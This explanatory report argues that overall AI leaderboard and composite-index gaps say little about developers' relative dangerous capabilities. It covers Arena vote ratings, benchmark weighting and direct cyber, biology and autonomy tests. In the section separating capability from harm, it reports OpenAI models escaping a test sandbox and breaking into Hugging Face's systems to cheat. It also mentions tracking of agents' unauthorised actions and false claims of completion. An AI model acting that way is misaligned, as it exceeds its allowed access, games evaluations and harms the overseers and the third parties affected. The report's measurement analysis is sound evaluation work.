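# Why overall AI leaderboard gaps mislead about developers' relative dangerous capabilities

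## Leaderboards, capability indices and tests of dangerous skills

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, looked level with the leading models on public rankings, but it did much worse than the strongest American models in a test of cyberattack skill. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* reported that it took first place on a public ranking for front-end coding, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put it third on an index that combines many benchmarks. A week after its release, the British and American government institutes that test AI models had it attack a simulated company network. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

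An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. Many people read these tables as standings in a race between companies or countries. Kimi K3 set off a debate over whether China's developers are erasing the American lead, which Coutures, Drew and Holmes described in *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*. They cited the coding leaderboard as a sign of how good the model was. People who work on security care about a narrower set of skills, called dangerous capabilities, that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused them or if a model exercised them without control. The main examples are cyber attack, help with biological weapons and long autonomous action. A table of overall scores may or may not track these skills.

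### Votes, indices and direct tests

A preference rating is a score computed from people's votes between pairs of anonymous model answers. The best known comes from Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, the visitor picks the better answer, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Votes cast with the names visible do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into ratings, much as chess ratings are computed from games. The visitor chooses the question and decides what counts as a good answer. The process does not include testing the model on a network or having a virologist check its answers.

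Arena also runs many boards, so "first on Arena" can mean several things. Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end code but only in the top ten for text. Some boards use more than votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the June 2026 launch of a ranking of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) that uses behavioural signals such as file downloads and retries.

A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one called the Intelligence Index. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Kimi K3 scored 57. The research group Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch calculates a model's score from whatever benchmark results exist for it, requiring at least four, and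 infers each benchmark's difficulty from the overlap between models. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability behind many tasks. It also warns that a highly specialised model may score low while being very capable in its own field. Epoch publishes a separate index for cyber skills, which uses benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

A direct test of dangerous capability sets the model a task from the field itself, or a safe stand-in for such a task, and scores what happens. Several bodies run them:

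- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, tests models across cyber, chemistry and biology, and autonomy.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tests American and Chinese models.
- METR, a non-profit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, concentrates on autonomy.
- SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, writes and runs tests of biological skill.
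- The developers test their own models, often before release.

These results don't amount to a ranking of developers by dangerous capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, but AISI says it wrote the report to show trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Direct tests measure dangerous capabilities more closely than leaderboard votes do, but they cover fewer models, and the evaluators keep the details of the riskiest tasks secret.

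### What the tests look like

Cyber capability covers finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving through a network once inside. The simplest tests resemble puzzles, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which evaluators hide a short string of text in a practice program and the model succeeds if it finds the string. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 narrow tasks at four difficulty levels, from work that a data analyst with no security training could attempt to work for someone with ten years of security experience. Each model had five tries per task and a token budget, which capped how much text it could process and produce.

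A cyber range is a larger test, in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. Kimi K3 attempted one called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders planted a route through it. Finishing it is evidence that a model can attack small, badly defended networks, but much weaker evidence that it can attack a bank's. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no planted route. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been one point below the top score on the Intelligence Index in July, never solved it.

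Biology is harder to test directly, because evaluators can't ask a model to make a pathogen and see whether it works. They measure related skills instead. AISI asks open-ended questions about laboratory technique and experiment design; its human experts scored 38% on the biology questions. It also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, and marks them out of ten. A mark below five means that an essential component is missing. One harmless example is designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that geneticists use routinely. The model has to find the right sequences in an online database, join them in the right order and save the result as a correctly formatted file. The models in AISI's report, which stops at October 2025, could often find the sequences but struggled to complete the whole task.

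Autonomy means completing a long piece of work without help. It matters for safety because an autonomous model might conduct AI research by itself or copy itself onto other computers. AISI tests simplified versions of both. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

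GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model ran. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success was not 50% on every two-hour task. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an autonomy score and a cyber score partly measure the same thing. METR also considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours because it lacks long enough tasks.

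### Models, developers and harm

A leaderboard ranks a model at particular settings. Arena (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 twice on its web-development board of 23 November 2026, at 1,828 and at 1,749, and the two entries differ only in how much effort the model puts into an answer. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 1,801, so Sonnet 5.5 ranked above or below it depending on the effort setting.

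The model is also distinct from the public version that customers use. Developers add safeguards to the public version to stop it from helping with harmful requests. They may train these into the model or apply them around it, for instance by filtering what users ask. When UK AISI / CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the closed American models, the evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. The comparison is a fair measure of capability but a poor guide to what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could have got from any of these models that week. The public versions of the American models had their safeguards on, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

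A developer is a company with several models, some of which it has not released. Arena lets companies enter unreleased models under codenames, and a company may try many variants before it picks one to publish.

Capability also has to be distinguished from a model's willingness to use it, the safeguards that restrict it, and any harm that follows. An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 illustrates the first distinction. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's models were taking an internal cybersecurity test when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The incident showed that the models were capable of this and also that they were disposed to do it, even though their assignment was to pass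 the test within the isolated environment. A capability score alone would have predicted only that they were capable of it.

Safeguards vary separately from both. CAISI reports them under their own heading, and found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on the American reference models. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. Anyone who runs it on their own machines can bypass the safeguards, however good they are, so what a determined user can extract depends almost entirely on the model's capability.

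Causing harm takes a person or group with some aim, and often equipment, as well as a capable and compliant model. In biology, AISI found that people without a scientific background who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. CSIS sets this beside a trial in which 153 participants did the physical work in a laboratory, where access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. A beginner with a better protocol still needs practical skill and laboratory supplies. Cyber attacks take place entirely on computers, so someone with the skill to carry one out faces far fewer additional obstacles to causing damage.

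### Four ways to state a gap

The overall gap is the difference between two models or developers on a preference rating or a composite index. The domain gap is the difference between them on tests in one field. Either gap can look trivial or enormous depending on the unit used to express it.

Rank is the crudest measure of the gap between models. On Arena's November web-development leaderboard, the models in second and third place had the same rating, 1,835. Ratings also have margins of error. On another of its front-end coding leaderboards, Arena rated the fifth-placed model at 1,674 points, plus or minus 11, and gave it a plausible rank anywhere from third to eighth.

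Points are better, but they have meaning only on their own scale. Epoch AI set its scale by assigning arbitrary scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and 150 to GPT-5.

On the cyber scale that UK AISI and CAISI use, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time. On a much harder task that the weaker model solves 1% of the time, the stronger model succeeds only about 9% of the time. The same 400-point lead can therefore appear as a gap of 41 percentage points on one test and 8 on another.

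The last unit is time. A model's or group's lag is how long it takes to reach a level after the frontier (the best result by any model up to a given date) first reached it. Policy makers like lags because they translate into time to prepare. But a model can have different lags on different tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind on the narrow cyber tasks, where it matched a model from February, and nearly seven months behind on the ranges, where it matched one from the previous November.

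For two developers, A and B, let *G* be the overall gap, A's overall score minus B's, and let *D* be the domain gap, A's score minus B's on tests of one dangerous capability. What can someone infer from *G* about which developer is ahead in that domain (the sign of *D*) and by how much (its size)?

Kimi K3's results show why the sign and size of a gap need separate answers. The model trailed the leader on both the Intelligence Index and the cyber range, so the index gave the right sign, while the front-end coding board, which Kimi K3 led, gave the wrong one. The index gap of three points and the cyber gap of eleven and a half steps of a network attack can't be compared in size until both are restated in a common unit such as months. AISI says its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so *D* has to be estimated separately for biology and autonomy.

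## What a human-preference rating measures

A preference rating estimates how often people would choose one model's answer over another's. An Arena visitor can pick one of two anonymous answers or declare a tie. The site draws a new pair of models after every vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. When Arena tightened its vote filters in July 2025, it dropped about 10% of votes because their prompts were too repetitive, and just under 4% because the visitor had tried to make a model reveal its identity.

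### From votes to ratings

The simplest ranking, by share of wins, would overrate a model that mostly met weak opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Arena began in the research group LMSYS, whose *Chatbot Arena* (2023) contains the site's first table. That table ranked nine models from about 4,700 votes using Elo, the chess system, which adjusts a player's rating after each game. Elo suits chess players because they improve and decline, but a released model normally stays the same. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that game-by-game updates never settle on such a model's true strength, while a fit to all the votes at once does.

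Arena now makes that kind of fit, using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model gets one number, and only the difference between two numbers matters. If *d* is model A's rating minus model B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them, and a model rated 100 points higher than its opponent has a 64% chance.

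On 16 July 2026, Kimi K3 took first place on the front-end coding board with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. With a 48-point lead, visitors comparing the two models' web pages would prefer Kimi K3's about 57% of the time, leaving ties aside (1/(1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 0.57). The Decoder described Kimi K3 as beating the other models "by a wide margin".

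Part of the lead may come from Arena's choice of which votes to count. Fable 5 scored 1,654 on Arena's 19 June leaderboard. On 12 July, Arena recomputed the model's coding score using only votes cast since 1 July, and on 16 July the score was 1,631. Kimi K3's lead over the June score would have been 25 points, equivalent to winning 54% of votes.

The number of votes also affects how precise a rating is. In LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (January 2026), a model with 1,647 votes had a margin of error of ±17 points, while one with 11,612 votes had a margin of ±8.

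The fit also assumes that a model is equally strong against every opponent. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never met. That is reasonable if each model is about equally good at everything. If A writes better stories and B writes better code, their ratings depend on how many visitors ask for each. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Those chats contained longer, harder prompts and more coding, so a model's rating could move without any change in the model.

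### The 2.7% American lead

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating and predict the same votes. A percentage gap between two ratings therefore has no meaning, just as 20 degrees Celsius is ten degrees warmer than 10 but not twice as hot.

A widely repeated figure about the AI race comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which compared the top American and Chinese models on Arena's text leaderboard in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The report gives the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7% and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". The same lead would be 1.6% if Arena added 1,000 points to every score, and 61% if it subtracted 1,400. The American model's expected share of votes would be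 about 56% in every case, because it depends only on the difference in points.

The other gaps that Stanford HAI report can be converted in the same way:

| Comparison | Points | Stanford HAI's percentage | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model over best open-weight model, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| The same, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| The same, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
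| Best American over best Chinese model, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| The same, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The report's summary puts the third of these gaps at 3.3% instead of 3.4%. 49 is 3.3% of the higher score and 3.4% of the lower one.

The Next Web (2026) wrote that the American lead had "collapsed to 2.7%" and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. These numbers can't show a trend, because only the 2023 figures are differences in the share of benchmark questions answered correctly. In Arena's ratings, the American lead did shrink a great deal between 2023 and early 2025, but it then grew from 5 points to 39 in the year before Stanford HAI called it closed.

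### Why votes miss dangerous skills

A 56% share of votes can mean that two models are nearly equal, or that they differ greatly on a few hard prompts and hardly at all on the rest. In November 2025 Arena launched a leaderboard restricted to expert-level prompts and found that only 5.5% of all prompts qualified. If one model won every comparison on those prompts and split the rest evenly with its rival, it would win 52.75% of all votes. That corresponds to a lead of 19 points, half the American lead over China in March 2026. Arena says that its expert prompts separate models more sharply, as this arithmetic would suggest.

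Requests to break into a network or grow a virus are presumably much rarer than expert prompts in general, so a model could be the only one able to do these things and its rating would barely rise.

Most voters couldn't judge whether the answers are correct anyway. Testing an exploit requires running it against the target software, and voters on the text board only read it. A voter with no laboratory training would probably miss a gap in a lab protocol and might well prefer the protocol that was worded more confidently.

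Refusals lower a model's rating regardless of what it can do. A model that declines to help with a break-in gives the visitor no useful answer to vote for, so it will usually lose to a weaker model that tries. Refusals can also distort direct tests of capability.

A text vote also tends to follow a short exchange, while a cyber range may require 32 linked steps. Arena's board for agents covers longer work with tools, and in October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index that tracks unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of completion in those sessions. The index measures how reliably agents behave for ordinary users, not how well they can hack.

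The front-end coding leaderboard covers a narrow kind of programming, although coding leaderboards look closer to cyber skill than overall ones do. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes the original version, in which a visitor asks for a web application, two models each build one, and people vote on the results. Visitors can judge this well because they can open and try both applications. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, models do well by making appealing applications that work as the user intended. Every model was told to act as an expert front-end engineer and a great designer. Finding a flaw in someone else's server takes a different kind of programming, in which the look of the result doesn't matter.

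The order was different on the text board, which covers mathematics, coding, creative writing and other open-ended requests. 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026) listed Fable 5 first for text in late July 2026 and Kimi K3 11th, with 1,485 points. Arena later listed Fable 5 at 1,506. A gap of about 20 points means visitors would choose Fable 5's answer 53% of the time, a smaller margin than Kimi K3's lead over Fable 5 on web pages.

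### Style control and Llama 4 Maverick

Voters also respond to presentation. Many prefer a long, well-formatted answer to a short plain one with the same content. Arena tries to remove this effect with style control, which adds terms for features such as length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry fit. With one such feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*d* + *b* × *s*)/400))

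where *s* is how much more of the feature A's answer has, and *b* is the number of rating points that each extra unit is worth to voters. The computer estimates *b* from the votes along with the ratings. The style-controlled rating then predicts how A would do against B if their answers matched in style. Stanford HAI took its scores from the style-controlled board, so its 39 points mean a 56% share between answers of equal length and formatting.

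Style control corrects only for features that someone has measured, so a warm tone or misplaced confidence can still win votes. In May 2026 Arena found two more biases in the chats it had converted into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to correct for both.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how a developer can raise a rating by catering to voters. Meta released the model in April 2025, and its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, included an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers soon noticed that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025),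 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the released version to the leaderboard.

The released version ranked 32nd, below several models that had been out for months, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Style control had accounted for little of the difference. With it on, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's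 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues published their critique the same month. They analysed two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their own experience of submitting models prompted the study.

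Singh and colleagues' main finding is that developers could privately test unreleased variants and see their scores before choosing which model to publish. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including Arena's image leaderboard. Google had ten between January and March 2025, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

Testing many variants inflates the best score because every score depends partly on luck. If a developer enters 20 equally good variants, the highest score will overstate how good any of them is. Singh and colleagues simulated this with variants whose true scores averaged 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. They also tested this on the real site, where two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069,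 with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also object that developers can collect the prompts visitors send to their models, and that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same training did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Of the paper's findings, this one bears most directly on dangerous capability, because it suggests that a developer can improve a model's results on Arena's kind of question without making the model more capable in general.

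Arena, then called LMArena, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores vary. Its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That gain adds less than two percentage points to a model's share of votes, and Arena said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance.

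LMArena defended its fairness by saying that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that its policy was unstated, citing rules published in March, when LMSYS (2024) described preview tests of upcoming models. But LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which implies that the old version did not.

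The two sides disagreed less about the data than it seemed. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity and accused the paper of reporting 8.8%. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and its total including open-weight models is 38.6%. LMArena also objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's.

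LMArena has the stronger argument about luck, because a lucky score fades once new people vote. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena distinguishes luck from a developer's choice among variants that really do differ, and defends that choice because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is fair for someone picking a chatbot, but it is a problem for someone inferring hacking skill, because the developer keeps the variant that voters like most and new votes won't remove that advantage. Two variants of one model could differ by 40 points on Arena and be equally good at attacking a network.

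Arena has since changed several of its rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. Since September 2025 it has marked scores based on votes from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models. A developer that wants a score published before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, a rule that addresses what Meta did with Maverick. But developers may still test several variants in private, see the results and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private variants, suggesting three at a time.

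### What the votes are good evidence for

A preference rating is good evidence of which model people will like for the kinds of requests they bring to that leaderboard. This makes it useful for choosing a chatbot or guessing which company will attract users. The ratings also have an advantage over fixed benchmarks because visitors write new prompts every day, so developers can't memorise the answers in advance.

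Large rating gaps support broader conclusions about capability. In May 2023 the best closed model, GPT-4, would have won about 73% of votes against the best open-weight model. A model that loses that often on everyday requests is probably also weaker at most difficult tasks, including dangerous ones.

Gaps of 20 to 50 points, which now separate many of the leading models, are much weaker evidence. Kimi K3's 48-point lead in front-end coding was a sound reason to expect good web pages from it. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and The Decoder described that score as far behind the best Western models. It also trailed them in the simulated network attack.

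## How a composite benchmark index hides differences between fields

A composite index avoids the main weakness of votes because it scores models on set tasks, most of which have checkable answers. But it combines many results into one number, so a model's score depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts, and tests of dangerous skills usually count for little.

### The weighted average

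Artificial Analysis uses the simplest method. It gives each test a weight, multiplies the model's score on that test by the weight, and adds up the results:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Each *s* is a score from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to one. The November 2026 version from Artificial Analysis has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
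|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Completes tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automates office workflows across several apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Makes changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out computing tasks by typing commands | 10% |
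| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions and loses credit for wrong guesses | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard exam questions | 10% |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the only benchmark in the index that lists security among its subjects, alongside software engineering, system administration, data processing and model training. If the five subjects had equal shares of its 66 tasks, security would make up 2% of the index. A model that solved every security task would then score two points higher than an otherwise identical model that solved none, which is less than Claude Fable 5's three-point lead over Kimi K3 in July.

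The security tasks are also milder than a network attack; an earlier edition of Terminal-Bench included breaking a cipher and recovering a password. Models sometimes refuse tasks, and a refusal counts as a failure. Terminal-Bench 4.0 omits two tasks because of this, but refusals cause many of the remaining errors.

Biology has a slightly larger share, about 4% of the index, because 19 of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science come from the life sciences. These tasks follow ordinary research practice, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

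The weights also determine how much a strength offsets a weakness. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work from 44 occupations. That test then made up 20% of the index, more than any other, according to weights Artificial Analysis (2026) had published in June. Kimi K3 also answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the correct one, rose from 39% to 51%. Accuracy had a weight of 8% and avoiding hallucination had 4%, so the accuracy gain added about one point to the model's index score and the rise in hallucination subtracted about half a point.

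In October, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from the index. It published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. Five of the nine tests in the June version have since been removed, and the other four have been revised. Kimi K3's July score of 57 is based on a different set of tests from a November score. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka makes the same point in *AA Intelligence Index*, and dates every set of scores for that reason.

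Artificial Analysis has good reasons to keep changing the tests, since they become too easy for newer models and developers train for the well-known ones. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* noted that the January version dropped three benchmarks that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had raised the share of the index based on private test material to 40%, double the June figure, to make the index harder to game.

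### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A weighted average works only if every model takes every test, which Epoch AI's index doesn't require. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

predicted score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. The curve has the same shape as the one Arena fits to votes, with a benchmark in place of the second model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, compares it to giving ratings to chess puzzles as well as to chess players.

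Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on its scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep slope, a model's expected score rises from 25% to 72% as its capability goes from 140 to 150. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a shallow slope, the same increase in capability raises the expected score only from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI separates models well when their capability is near its difficulty, but it can't distinguish two models far above it.

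A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the recorded scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best guess. Nobody assigns weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks has much the same effect, because a skill that few of them measure will barely influence *C*.

CAISI uses a simpler formula without the slope. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) used an approach based on item response theory (IRT). The method comes from educational testing, where it compares students by which exam questions they answer correctly. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question:

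chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty. CAISI's main chart draws on 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The fit gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Cyber therefore counts for a fifth of the result, about ten times the share it would have in Artificial Analysis' index if Terminal-Bench's tasks were divided evenly.

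### What one number does to an uneven model

Both formulas give each model a single ability value that covers all fields. For example, a test suite might have equal numbers of mathematics and cyber tasks, all equally difficult. Model A solves half of the tasks in each field. Model B solves 80% of the mathematics tasks and 20% of the cyber tasks.

CAISI's formula would give A and B the same ability. When two models attempt the same tasks, each model's best-fitting θ depends only on the weighted number of tasks it solves, not on which ones. The fitted formula would predict that B solves half of the cyber tasks, but B solves a fifth. A's odds of solving a cyber task are four times B's, even though the overall gap is zero.

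A single ability also forces models into the same order in every field. If one model has a higher θ than another, the formula gives it a better chance on every task in the suite. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows this problem by adding people to the comparison. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale can't place people above those models on one test and below them on the other, so the paper gives each model four abilities.

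Ho and colleagues accept that the single-number assumption is false and say they chose it for simplicity. They also looked at where its predictions failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that mix text and images. Two companies with equal overall scores could therefore have models with quite different strengths.

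The size of a gap on these scales also depends on the curve used to relate benchmark scores to capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that the standard curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Other curves can fit the data just as well but would give different distances between models. The models would mostly stay in the same order, so an index is better evidence of which models are ahead overall than of how far ahead they are.

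### DeepSeek V4 Pro, test by test

CAISI published the scores behind its overall result, which show what the single number leaves out. These are the percentages for DeepSeek's model and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
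| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| *All fields* | *Fitted ability, in points* | *1260* | *999* | *800* |

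CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

On the five science and mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 90.6% and Opus 4.6 averages 88.8%. On the other four, DeepSeek averages 49% and Opus averages 62%. DeepSeek is slightly ahead on the exam-style questions but well behind on the cyber test.

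The order therefore depends on the weights, but only very uneven weights reverse it. If each test counts equally within its group, DeepSeek scores higher only when the science and mathematics tests carry more than about 88% of the total weight. If the five fields count equally, as in CAISI's fit, a simple average gives Opus about 71% and DeepSeek about 63%.

The size of the gap in a composite index depends heavily on how the index weights each field. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 2 percentage points in mathematics, by 39 in cyber and by 20 in a simple average of the five fields. An index builder could report almost any lead between 2 and 39 points by changing only the weights.

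### Why mathematics no longer separates the models

The gap in mathematics is small partly because the leading models all score near the maximum on the tests. CAISI puts GPT-5.4 mini's overall ability at 749 points, 511 below GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.4 mini still averages 92% on the three mathematics tests, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI's formula shows how the ceiling on scores hides a difference in ability. A model that solves 96% of a set of equally difficult problems has odds of 24 to 1 of solving each one. A model with ten times those odds, 240 to 1, would solve 99.6%. PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems, so the stronger model would solve only about two more.

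Differences of one or two problems can easily fall within measurement error. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives standard errors of around one point for most scores on these three tests. It also notes that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a particular prompt supplied by the developer, a larger difference than most of those between models in DeepSeek's table. In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0% (with a standard error of 3.5 points), but Mythos Preview did far better on both cyber tests.

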